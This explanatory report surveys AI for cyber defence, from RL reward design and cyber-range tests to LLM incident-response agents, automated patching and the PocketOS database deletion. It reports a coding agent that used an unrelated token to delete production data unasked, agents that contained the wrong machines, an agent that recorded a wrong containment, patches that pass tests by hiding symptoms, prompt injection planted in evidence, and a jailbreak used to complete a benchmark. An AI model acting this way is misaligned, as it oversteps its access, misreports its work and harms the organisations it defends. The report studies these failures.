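In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), the defending agent loses 1 point for each step that an enterprise server is compromised, and 1 point once for restoring it. With 30 steps left, the agent loses 1 point if it restores the server and the attacker doesn't return, and 30 if it leaves the server compromised. A compromised user machine loses the agent only 0.1 points per step, so restoring it takes ten steps to make up for the 1-point penalty, unless doing so also stops the attacker from getting further. The agent loses 10 points if an attack on the operational server succeeds.

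In the experiments by Bates and colleagues, an agent trains for 2.5 million steps, divided into 25,000 episodes of 100 steps each. In PPO, the most common training method, a neural network turns each observation into a probability for every action. Training gradually raises the probability of actions that led to a higher total reward than expected and lowers the probability of the rest.

### The field in 2023

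In *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (June 2023), a joint report by CSET and the Alan Turing Institute, Lohn, Knack and colleagues found no autonomous defence system in operational use and expected the technology to take years. In the literature they reviewed, reinforcement learning papers on detecting attacks outnumbered those on responding to them five to one.

The agents were also very small. The winner of CAGE 2 had 20,938 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 8.2 million for the Go program AlphaGo and 450 for a typical agent that balances a pole on a cart. It considered only 36 of the available actions. Real networks offer far more choices. Even ten computers, each running ten programs with ten settings per program, have 1,000 settings to change.

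### Simple and detailed rewards

Designers have trouble expressing a company's goals as a numerical reward. Lohn and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems, which it could achieve by turning them all off. Penalties for disruption can prevent this, but to set them, designers must decide how much each kind of harm counts relative to the others, often with little justification.

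Yawning Titan, a simulator from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, has a reward scheme that subtracts 10 points for isolating a machine and adds half a point for doing nothing. Compromised machines lower the score only when they make up more than 30% of the network. Based on the parts of the scheme that Bates and colleagues reproduce, an agent could leave 15 of 50 machines under an attacker's control and still gain half a point per step by doing nothing.

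Bates and colleagues tested whether simpler rewards produce better defenders. They used Yawning Titan to simulate chains of 2 to 50 machines. The attacker moves along the chain, attacking in 90% of steps, and its attacks never fail. The defending agent can scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy. They also used MiniCAGE, a faster and corrected version of CAGE 2. For each setup, they trained 25 agents from scratch and tested each one over 1,000 episodes.

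Agents with different rewards can't be compared by points, so Bates and colleagues counted compromised machines. Simulators normally check the network only at the end of a step. If the attacker takes a third machine and the agent restores it within the same step, the check finds two compromised machines and misses the third. Bates and colleagues use the higher number:

$$\text{score} = \max(3, 2) = 3$$

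This matters because a real intruder may need only a moment on a machine to copy its passwords.

The table shows the average score, where lower is better. The Yawning Titan figures are for agents that trained with PPO and could use decoys, across all network sizes.

| Reward per step in Yawning Titan | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE equivalent |
|---|---:|---:|
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 |
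| +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested |
| −1 for each compromised machine, plus costs for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |
| −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 | 2.77 |

The two rewards with a bonus for a clean network did much better in Yawning Titan. On the 50-machine network, when the attacker moved first in each step, all 25 agents with either bonus found the best possible strategy, which scores 0.9 because the attacker takes one machine in 90% of steps and the agent immediately restores it. None of the agents with a penalty for each machine found it, and their average scores were 10 or higher. But when the order of moves was random and the attacker could sometimes move twice in a row, even agents trained with the best reward had an average score of 18.

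A simple reward isn't enough by itself. Agents trained with a penalty for losing every machine did worst, because they rarely received it, and received it even less often as they improved. Agents can earn the bonus for a clean network from the first step, since every episode starts with one. When Bates and colleagues gave agents a point for each clean machine, they did about as badly as agents that lost a point for each compromised one, so the bonus's advantage doesn't come from using positive numbers.

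There were exceptions. When the defender moved first and was trained with a different method, DQN, the penalty for each machine had the lowest, and best, average score: 0.77, compared with 1.25 and 2.12 for the two bonuses.

In MiniCAGE, the bonus is for keeping the attacker confined to the user machines, and the detailed penalties are the standard CAGE ones. The difference in average score was much smaller there, and other results favoured the standard penalties:

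| MiniCAGE result | Bonus only | Bonus, and penalty for disrupted server | Standard penalties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average score | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Score in the worst 5% of cases | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Privileged access to enterprise servers per episode | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |

Agents trained with only the bonus kept the attacker mostly on user machines, but the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often as it did against agents trained with the standard penalties. Oddly, agents trained with an explicit penalty for these disruptions suffered far more of them than agents trained with only the bonus.

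Bates and colleagues think that confining an attacker to user machines is better security, and suggest that further tuning might reduce the disruptions. But if the operational server controlled a production line, its owner would probably prefer the agents with the standard penalties. Scoring agents by the number of compromised machines also involves a judgement about what matters, because it treats every machine as equally important.

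### A test on 37 virtual machines

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test on a cyber range, which is a network built for practising attack and defence. The range had 37 virtual machines running Windows or Linux. The similar experiments that the team found all used fewer than ten.

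An automated attack tool called Lore had two hours per episode. In its "Guided" setting, it took the fastest route to the payroll server. In its "Exploratory" setting, it chose targets more randomly and took over more machines. In some episodes, simulated employees sent emails and opened files. Every 30 seconds, the defender received new alerts, translated into suspected attack steps. It could switch a machine off or block the machine's traffic to other parts of the network, but had no command to undo either action.

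An outside party rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At each step, the defender receives a penalty equal to the sum of the first two ratings for a machine the attacker controls. The penalty is the availability rating for a machine that is switched off, and half that for one whose traffic is blocked. For the payroll server, the penalty per step is 7 when the attacker controls it, 5 when it is off and 2.5 when its traffic is blocked. For a file server, the penalty is 4 whether the attacker controls it or it is off, so switching it off helps only if this also stops the attacker from reaching other machines.

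Nyberg and colleagues compared four automated options in 134 episodes. One did nothing and another followed a fixed rule that responded to every suspected attack step. The other two were reinforcement learning agents that had trained in a simulator. One of them trained with noise, meaning that the simulator gave it false alerts 1% of the time and hid real attack steps equally often. Five people with experience in analysing logs also did the task. The table shows average total costs, so lower is better:

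| Defender | Guided, no users | Guided, with users | Exploratory, no users | Exploratory, with users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Learned agent | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Learned agent, trained with noise | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| People | not tested | 2,956 | not tested | 2,875 |

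Against the Guided attacker, doing nothing was better than every automated defender. That attacker took over few valuable machines, so the defenders did more harm than they prevented. With simulated employees present, the ordinary learned agent reduced attack damage by about 1,400 points but caused 11,770 points of disruption.

The employees raised costs mainly by causing false alerts. For each type of attack step, the average chance of a false alert at each time step rose from 1.7% without them to 3.3% with them. Against the Guided attacker, this roughly doubled the costs of the fixed rule and the ordinary learned agent.

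When employees were present, training with noise cut the learned agent's cost by 56% against the Guided attacker and 40% against the Exploratory one. The agent chose to wait 94% of the time, up from 85%. It had trained with fewer false alerts than it encountered in the cyber range, so a noisier simulator might improve it further. Its costs against the Exploratory attacker varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 4,700.

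Against the Guided attacker, the human defenders allowed more attack damage than the automated ones but caused only 815 points of disruption. Their total was about the same as for doing nothing. Against the Exploratory attacker, their total was a third of the best agent's.

Only three people faced the Guided attacker and two the Exploratory one, and their individual totals ranged from 2,372 to 3,497. The comparison suggests that people handled false alerts better than the agents on this network, but the sample is too small to estimate the gap for typical analysts. The people could also read the original alerts in a dashboard, while the agents received only the simplified version, which may account for part of the difference.

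The ranking also depends on the cost weights. Based on the average costs, the agent trained with noise would beat doing nothing against the Guided attacker with employees present only if attack damage counted about 3.4 times as heavily. Nyberg and colleagues say roughly 30% more would be enough, but that figure fits only the episodes without employees. Against the Exploratory attacker with employees present, the agent would still beat doing nothing if attack damage counted 29% less. A company that feared data theft much more than downtime could therefore reasonably reach the opposite conclusion from the same experiment.

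For several rounds Lore wasn't working properly, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They found the fault only when they tested a defender that did nothing and it did very well. An early version of the traffic block also stopped the blocked machine from sending alerts, so the agent had no information about it. At first, the simulated employees kept turning machines back on after the defender had switched them off.

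### From simulator to network

Researchers train agents in simulators partly to save time. At five seconds per step, the 2.5 million steps in the CAGE experiments would take 145 days on a running network. But an agent can learn to exploit features of the simulator that no real network has.

Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 25 experts, divide this gap into two parts. One is the difference between the simulated machines, users and attackers and the real ones. The other arises when designers turn a network into observations, actions and rewards, so even a perfect copy of a company's network wouldn't remove it. For example, some simulators tell the agent directly which machines are compromised. The workshop's participants called these "magic" observations, because no monitoring tool could reliably provide them. Many simulators also make attacker and defender take turns, while a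 real intruder can act as the defender is still restoring a server.

How much performance an agent loses outside its simulator varies widely. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026), an attacking agent that won 99.1% of episodes in its own simulator won 47.4% in another. Hicks and colleagues mention a British programme that had some success in moving a defending agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware, though it took considerable engineering.

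*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agents succeeded only 66% of the time after moving from a simulator to a matching network of virtual machines. The paper's own agent trains without a separate simulator, on a network of eight virtual machines with real software and simulated users. It learns a model from its experience on that network to predict what will happen next, and it practices mostly inside the model. Three days of training at five seconds per step allow only about 52,000 steps on one network. In that time, the agent learned to lose about half as many points as two standard methods with the same computing power.

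This makes training on realistic networks much more practical, but the tests used only two attackers, both following fixed scripts. Training this way on a company's live network would still disrupt people's work, because the agent has to try isolating and restarting machines to learn what happens.

### New attackers and changing networks

An agent trained against fixed attackers may fail against one that adapts. Potteiger and colleagues tested two strong CAGE 2 defenders, including the competition's winner. Neither of the two standard attackers ever disrupted the operational server. They then trained new attackers to beat each defender. Against the winner, a new attacker disrupted the server in 66% of steps, using only the actions available to the standard attackers.

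The other defender, KEEP, withstood an attacker limited to the original actions. But an attacker that could also use a stealthier break-in, which monitoring detected only 10% of the time, disrupted the server in 71% of steps. Retraining KEEP against this attacker cut the disruption to 8% of steps, but KEEP then scored slightly worse against the two standard attackers. Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained defender against the same attacker it had trained with, so a different attacker might still find a new weakness.

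Ordinary changes to a network can also make an agent unusable. The CAGE 2 agent has four input bits for each of 13 machines, or 52 in total, and adding a machine would raise that to 56. Its list of actions would grow too, so the neural network would have to be resized and retrained. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) avoids this with a neural network that condenses data about any number of machines into 70 numbers. The agent then chooses from five general actions, such as "restore the most compromised machine", and ordinary code identifies that machine.

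They tested this in CAGE 4, a later challenge with false alerts and five network segments to defend. Reusing one agent in all five segments gave an average reward of −2,048, compared with −2,825 for ordinary agents trained separately for each segment. Doing nothing scored −6,650, worse than acting at random, although in the cyber range doing nothing had beaten every automated defender against the Guided attacker. A test of a defence agent therefore needs to include doing nothing as a comparison. The reused agent faced segments of different sizes, but they all belonged to the same simulated network, which is a much easier test than moving to another company.

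In *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (2025), Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues tried to prepare agents for change with an approach based on open-ended learning, in which an agent trains on a wide range of tasks instead of one. They varied the network's size, the attacker's aims and how well the attacker imitated ordinary users. The tasks became harder as the agent improved and easier when it struggled.

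In a further test, agents defended a network of 200 machines against a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. An agent trained only on other attacks did better than one trained only on this attack. The more specialised agent, however, gave users better service when no attack was under way. Real networks are not under attack most of the time, so a small loss of everyday service could outweigh better protection during a rare attack.

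### Reading a learned policy

An agent's policy, which is what it has learned to do in each situation, is harder to check than the playbook in the previous section. The playbook has two conditions, so someone could try all four combinations. A CAGE 2 observation has 52 bits, which gives about 4.5 quadrillion combinations. Many can never occur, but there are still far too many to try, and reading the neural network's weights doesn't show why the agent would isolate one server and leave another running.

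Nyberg and colleagues trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate one of their agents. People can read such a tree, but this one referred to particular machines, while the agent's policy also applied to networks with different machines. The tree therefore didn't fully represent what the agent had learned.

Counting an agent's actions can reveal its habits. In MiniCAGE, agents trained with the standard penalties restored machines 86 times per episode, and 57 of those restorations were of enterprise servers. Agents trained with the bonus alone restored machines 66 times per episode, and 63 of those restorations were of user machines. Bates and colleagues attribute the difference to the standard penalties, which penalize restoring a user machine heavily relative to leaving it compromised. Hicks and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, along with records of which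 machines attackers reach and how often, because the average reward alone can hide a poor strategy. These counts are unlikely to show what an agent would do in a situation that never came up in testing.

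## Language-model agents that investigate, contain and repair

A CAGE 2 agent needs retraining whenever someone adds a machine to the network. Large language models avoid this problem by working with text, which includes logs, alerts, a company's own documents, and the commands that search logs or isolate a machine. Researchers and security companies have therefore built agents around general-purpose models without training them on the networks they defend. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) lists several such agents from 2024 and 2025 and identifies the lack of comprehensive standard tests for incident response as a problem. Researchers have since published several tests, but they measure quite different things.

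### One alert, step by step

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built a simple agent to compare language models. The model writes a thought about what to check next, then an action, such as a command that searches a recording of network traffic. Ordinary software runs the command. The output can be very long, so the model summarises the parts relevant to the question. The summary goes into a running history, which the model reads before writing its next thought. The loop ends when the model answers the question, gives up or runs out of turns.

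Given the alert about Zurich and São Paulo, an agent of this kind might proceed as follows:

1. It reads the alert, which names the account, the two cities and the 40 minutes between the logins.
2. It queries the account's login history and finds no earlier login from Brazil.
3. It considers two explanations, a VPN and a stolen password. It looks up the São Paulo address, which belongs to a home internet provider and not to a VPN company.
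4. It searches the mail logs and finds that the São Paulo session set up a rule forwarding all the employee's mail to an outside address.
5. It gives the verdict "stolen password" and lists these records as evidence.
6. It proposes disabling the account, or disables it if it has permission.

The model chose step 4 after seeing the result of step 3, whereas in a playbook someone would have had to write that step in advance. Choosing steps this way helps when an attack doesn't follow a familiar pattern, but another run might skip the mail logs, and a tester can't list every path the agent could take.

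### What the model has learned and what people tell it

The model's general knowledge comes from pretraining, a form of self-supervised learning in which it predicts the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, including manuals, program code and reports of past attacks. It may therefore recognise mail forwarding as a common attacker's trick without any labelled examples from the company. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and use tools.

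The agent receives everything specific to its job as text. Jajodia and colleagues gave their agent no extra training. They told it to act as a security analyst, described the incident, listed the names of the evidence files and offered some advice on tools. A company can also store notes for its agent, such as which address belongs to the backup server.

Most of these agents are self-directed in that they choose their own actions, but their models' weights don't change as they work. One model usually serves many customers, and training it on one company's logs could expose confidential data to the others or make the model lose something it had learned. A fixed model is also easier to test.

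A language-model agent's behaviour can still change when someone edits its saved notes or the vendor replaces its model. If someone saves a note that logins from São Paulo are harmless, every later investigation starts from that assumption. An attacker who gets a false note saved achieves much the same as one who poisons training data, although a person can read and delete a note far more easily than correct a neural network's weights. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found that the same change of instructions could improve one model's results and worsen another's, so a company may have to rewrite and retest its instructions each time the model is replaced.

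### Tests of investigation

In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), agents search 57 tables of logs from Microsoft security services to answer questions about attacks. The researchers generated 7,542 questions by linking related records, so an agent has to follow evidence from one record to another. The best model at the time scored 0.606 out of 1.

Jajodia and colleagues tested 11 models on 25 incidents with 229 questions in total. The best model answered every question correctly in only eight incidents. This is a strict standard. With about nine questions per incident, an agent that got 88% of them right would complete fewer than a third of the incidents if its mistakes were spread at random:

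$$0.88^9 \approx 0.32$$

Models did much worse on harder cases. On incidents that required searching a copy of a computer's memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 87% of the questions in easy cases and 33% in hard ones. Both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did much better than models from the previous year and a half.

The incidents came from websites that train junior analysts, and solutions to them are online, so the models may have seen some of the answers in pretraining. The researchers reworded the material and removed names to make this less likely. Their questions also gave the agents some guidance, since asking whether there is evidence of port scanning hints that they should look for it. Some of the work triggered policy-violation errors with GPT-5. The researchers completed the test using a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions), which a company could hardly rely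 on during an attack.

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave agents less help, requiring them to find attacks in a database of raw Windows logs. The test covered 105 attack procedures and more than 880 runs, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. To pass, a model had to find more than half the evidence for every type of attacker goal, and none of the 11 models did. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 46% of the evidence on average, according to Security Today (2026). It found 63% of the evidence of attackers preparing their tools and accounts, but only 25% of the evidence of them gathering data to steal. The test comes from Simbian, which sells AI for security teams and benefits if customers believe that a general-purpose model isn't enough. Even so, the low scores are plausible, because finding an attack in raw logs is harder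 than investigating one that has already been flagged.

Anand and colleagues also tested how well models reject false alarms. In part of the test, the models received logs from a large DARPA dataset in blocks of 400 lines. The tasks included deciding whether an alert was real and finding each connection that an intruder used to move to another machine.

| Model | Attacks recognised | Harmless blocks flagged | Moves between machines found |
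|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 | 1 of 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 | 3 of 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 | 1 of 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 | 7 of 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 | 6 of 19 |

All five models recognised every attack, but this is little evidence of skill for the two Gemini models. A model got credit if it flagged any block of an attack's logs, and each attack spanned three to seven blocks. Flagging 80% of blocks at random would catch even the shortest attack 99% of the time. Flagging 8% at random, the rate at which GPT-5 flagged harmless blocks, would catch all five attacks less than 1% of the time, so GPT-5's result reflects some skill.

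The larger models weren't reliably better than the smaller ones. Many false alarms came from unusual file names or large amounts of activity, which also cause false alarms in simple anomaly detectors. When a model correctly identified an attack, its explanation was usually accurate, but that is little help to an analyst who doesn't yet know whether the verdict is right.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores are better evidence of which tasks are hard than of what the best agents can do in December 2026.

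### Acting on a verdict

An agent that correctly identifies a compromised machine may also isolate an unaffected one. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) let four models isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts. In each simulated incident, an intruder sends a deceptive email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine and tries to steal data. The agent has 15 steps, and the attack continues while it investigates.

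The table shows results from 40 incidents per model. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Model | Average step of first containment | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Wrong containment when it acted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 9.0 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 8.6 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

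Barnes concludes that the models could identify the threat but lacked restraint, and that Sonnet 4.5 showed more restraint than GPT-5.2. Sonnet did wait longer, but its error rate was lower mostly because it took no action in 15 of the 40 incidents. When it did act, it made at least one mistake nearly as often as the others. For each model, fewer than 55% of containment actions came after the agent had looked at trusted evidence about the target.

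The models took about 0.43 wrong actions for each correct one. By the rule for acting on an alarm, acting is worthwhile if a correct action prevents more than 0.43 times the harm a wrong one causes, so these agents might do more good than harm during a real attack. But every incident in the test contained an attack, while most alerts in a working security centre are false. An agent that isolates machines this readily could do far more damage there.

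A second agent that checks the first helps only if its objections have some effect. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which a lead agent isolated the wrong one of two gateways that staff use to connect from outside. An analyst agent identified the right gateway and objected, but the lead refused to change the target. In its final report, the analyst described the right gateway as compromised but recorded the wrong one as contained.

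### Hostile text in the evidence

A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, so it may follow an instruction that an intruder has planted in an email or a filename. This is called prompt injection, and Slankamenac warned about it. Security agents can't avoid it by refusing to read suspicious material, because their job is to examine it.

Barnes planted such text in the simulated incidents. Crude attempts to override the agent's instructions worked in 0–7% of cases, depending on the model, and complicated ones in 0–10%. Text that fitted the situation worked most often, in 15–25% of cases. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 89%, although a model that resists one attempt may well resist similar ones.

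The test counts an attack as successful only when the agent acts on a name or address that appeared nowhere except in the hostile text. It would miss an attack that persuaded the agent to close the case and do nothing, which is probably what most intruders want. The other tests mostly don't cover hostile text. Anand and colleagues didn't test deliberate attempts to deceive the models, and Jajodia and colleagues assumed that the evidence was intact.

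Unlike poisoned training data, hostile text doesn't change the model, so its effect normally ends with the investigation. It lasts longer if the agent copies a false conclusion into its stored notes.

### What vendors' figures leave out

In a product announcement published by Help Net Security, SentinelOne says its agent carries out more than 8,500 critical investigations a day and is used by more than a third of eligible customers. The company also says the agent investigates nearly three times as many alerts as customers' analysts investigate by hand, and that in one weekend it handled over 5,000 critical alerts, taking minutes on each. Customers decide which actions the agent may take without approval.

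These figures show that companies are using such agents on a large scale, but not how often the agent is right. The announcement gives no rate of false alarms, missed attacks, wrongly isolated machines or verdicts that analysts overturned.

Suppose 1% of the 8,500 daily alerts are real, and the agent performs like the one in *SIR-Bench*, which kept 97% of real attacks and rejected 73% of false alarms. It would save analysts from reviewing about 6,100 false alarms a day, but it would also close two or three alerts about real attacks. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those mistakes, reviewers would have to reopen about 7,200 closed alerts, more than the agent closes in a day. Staging attacks and counting how many the agent closes would take much less work.

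### Repairing a network

Isolating a machine does not fix the weakness that let the intruder in. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) about joint work with the National Cyber Security Centre, lists strengthening systems as a use of AI, alongside investigation and response.

*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to change the settings of firewalls, switches and other equipment after an attack, so that the same attack would be blocked. One agent suggests a fix, another turns it into commands, and a third criticises the commands before they run. The agents work on a copy of the network that runs the manufacturers' real software. The researchers then replay the attack on the altered copy and check that its computers can still reach each other and the internet.

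Fixes produced this way hindered the attack and passed the connectivity checks in 46.7% of cases, compared with 10.7% when a single agent did everything. Dividing the work between agents accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement, and repeated criticism accounted for the rest.

Any reduction in the attacker's progress counted as success, which is a fairly low standard. Combining several successful fixes stopped only about half of the attack's steps. The connectivity checks sent a test signal across the local network and requested a web page, so a fix that broke the payroll program could have passed. The attacker followed a fixed script, while a real one might find a way around the new settings. Still, replaying the attack provides much better evidence than another model's opinion of the fix, and a failed fix on a copy of the network harms nobody.

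### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Many attacks exploit flaws in a program's code, and removing those flaws requires changing the code. DARPA ran a competition from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and patch such flaws without human help. DARPA announced Team Atlanta as the winner in August 2025 (*AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025). Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*.

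Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 tasks based on real open-source software. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the scored tasks. Most were new, so that the answers couldn't have been in the models' training data.

The systems found flaws partly by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail. In a later experiment by Zhang and colleagues, fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws. Language models helped most with the rest, where an input had to follow a complicated format or pass a series of checks before it reached the faulty code.

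After finding an input that triggered a failure, a system typically looked for the cause, wrote a patch and rebuilt the program. It then reran the input to check whether the failure was gone, and most systems also ran the project's own tests. If the patch failed, the system tried again.

MeriTalk reported after the final that the teams had found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and submitted 11 viable patches for real flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws found and 12 patched.

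Much of the difference between the teams came from how reliably their systems ran rather than from skill at finding flaws. Two strong systems stopped making progress partway through, probably because one program needed about a terabyte of disk space. A third system ran out of memory on its main machine and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic methods would have finished in the top three if it had worked reliably throughout.

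### Why a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong

A test shows what a program does with one input. Even if a patch stops the known failure and the project's tests pass, the program may still fail on another input or do something wrong that no test covers.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happened by giving two simpler agents the failing inputs and having experts review their patches. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 of the 63 flaws, but the reviewers found 20 of them wrong. The other agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, and 26 were wrong. Some of the mistakes were:

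- **Hiding the symptom.** When a program was stuck in an endless loop, agents often added a fixed limit on the number of rounds. The program no longer hung, but the fault that caused the loop was still there.
- **Fixing one route to the flaw.** Some patches corrected the code that had called a faulty function and left the function alone, so other parts of the program could still trigger the failure.
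- **Changing what the program does.** One patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.
- **Adding a flaw.** Another patch removed a command that released memory, so the program used more and more of it.

Among the finalists, Team Atlanta got 16% of its patches wrong, and Trail of Bits, which came second, got 21% wrong. One team had no wrong patches, though it submitted relatively few. Two others got only 32% and 23% right, mostly because they submitted many bad patches for one or two tasks. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch on several failing inputs, fuzz the patched program or have a model review the result. These precautions are sensible, but the teams differed in so many ways that we can't tell from the competition how much each precaution helped.

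### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs around 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. According to Cybersecurity360's *PHP2Shell* (2026), OpenAI and the security companies Calif and Wiz had reported the flaws that summer and helped check the fixes. AI had helped find the flaws and build working attacks that showed how serious they were.

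One of the flaws appears when PHP runs out of memory. PHP abandons its current work and jumps to its clean-up code, which may treat half-finished data as complete. An attacker who controls that data can use this to take over the process. Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said that the underlying flaws were decades old, but that exploiting them took a chain of steps at the limit of what human researchers could do.

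*PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known about the bug for two years, so AI did not discover it entirely from scratch. The maintainers had not thought it urgent and had disagreed about how to fix it without breaking other software. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. If AI makes it much easier to find flaws and prove that they are dangerous, the shortage of people to review and fix them becomes a bigger problem.

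A patch also protects only those who install it. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* reports that an attack tool was already circulating when the fixes came out. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that couldn't patch at once to consider taking their systems offline.

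Less than a month later, PHP released another set of critical fixes, described in Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. One fixed a flaw that bypassed the October patch, so everyone who had updated had to update again. Root.cz's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* explains that PHP could stop while writing a visitor's session file, leaving a mixture of old and new data that it later read as valid. The October flaw was similar, but the half-finished data was in memory instead of a file. The case shows how a repair can work as intended and still leave a similar flaw open. It isn't evidence against AI patching in particular, since Cybersecurity360 credits AI with helping to find the October flaws, but not with writing the patches.

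### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof based on a program's code can show that a certain kind of failure can't happen for any input. Testing every input is often impractical. There are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible 16-byte inputs, so a computer testing a million a second would need roughly $10^{25}$ years to test them all.

Even experts find such proofs slow to write and easy to get wrong. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that the work suits language models because their mistakes do little harm. A proof checker, which is a small program, examines every step and rejects an invalid proof, and the model can try again. An engineer at the software company Galois wrote in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code could complete many difficult steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project.

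Suppose an agent sets out to prove that an image library never makes a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list. It might prove a statement of this form:

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ of size at most } n\text{, the program makes no memory error}$$

This is far stronger than passing a test, but each part of the statement limits what it covers. An input larger than $n$ could still cause an error. If the proof covers only a program that does one thing at a time, it may not hold for an application that uses the library for several tasks at once. The proof also rules out only memory errors, so a login program that accepted every password could still satisfy the statement.

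The statement also depends on assumptions about how the computer behaves. A proof about PHP that assumed memory never ran out could be valid even with the October flaw present.

Proof checking doesn't show whether people have chosen the right statement to prove. In *lf-lean*, Theorem Labs' project to translate proofs between two languages, people defined once what a correct translation was, and software checked each result against that definition. Theorem Labs reports that this was 350 times as fast as verifying the work by hand. But a mistake in the definition could affect every result, so people should spend much of the time they save on checking the definition.

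### The PocketOS deletion

Giving an agent access it doesn't need is dangerous even if its verdicts and patches improve. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Cursor wasn't a security agent, but security agents use similar models and often have more access.

Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a set of credentials didn't match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions included a rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.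 Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms which command and token the agent used, and that nobody had asked it to delete the data. But Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed and admits that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane also wrote that the newest usable backup was three months old. Railway kept separate backups elsewhere and later recovered the data, which Crane confirmed, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The deletion therefore caused a serious interruption, but not the permanent loss that Crane's first post suggested.

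The "confession" in Crane's title is weaker evidence than the record of the command. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A language model generates such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context, so the explanation may not describe what led to the command.

Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface. An agent investigating a break-in is even more likely to come across a powerful token, because its work includes searching machines for exposed passwords and keys.

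## How much authority to give a system that learns and acts

PocketOS's database would probably have stayed online if the agent had needed a person's permission to delete it. A person who approves an action before it happens is called a human in the loop, while one who watches the software act and can intervene is called a human on the loop. Approval seems a sensible safeguard for security agents too, but there is a serious argument for letting them take some defensive actions without it. The argument rests on three claims: attacks move faster than people can respond, there are more alarms than people can review, and the software's mistakes do less harm than waiting does.

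### How fast attackers move

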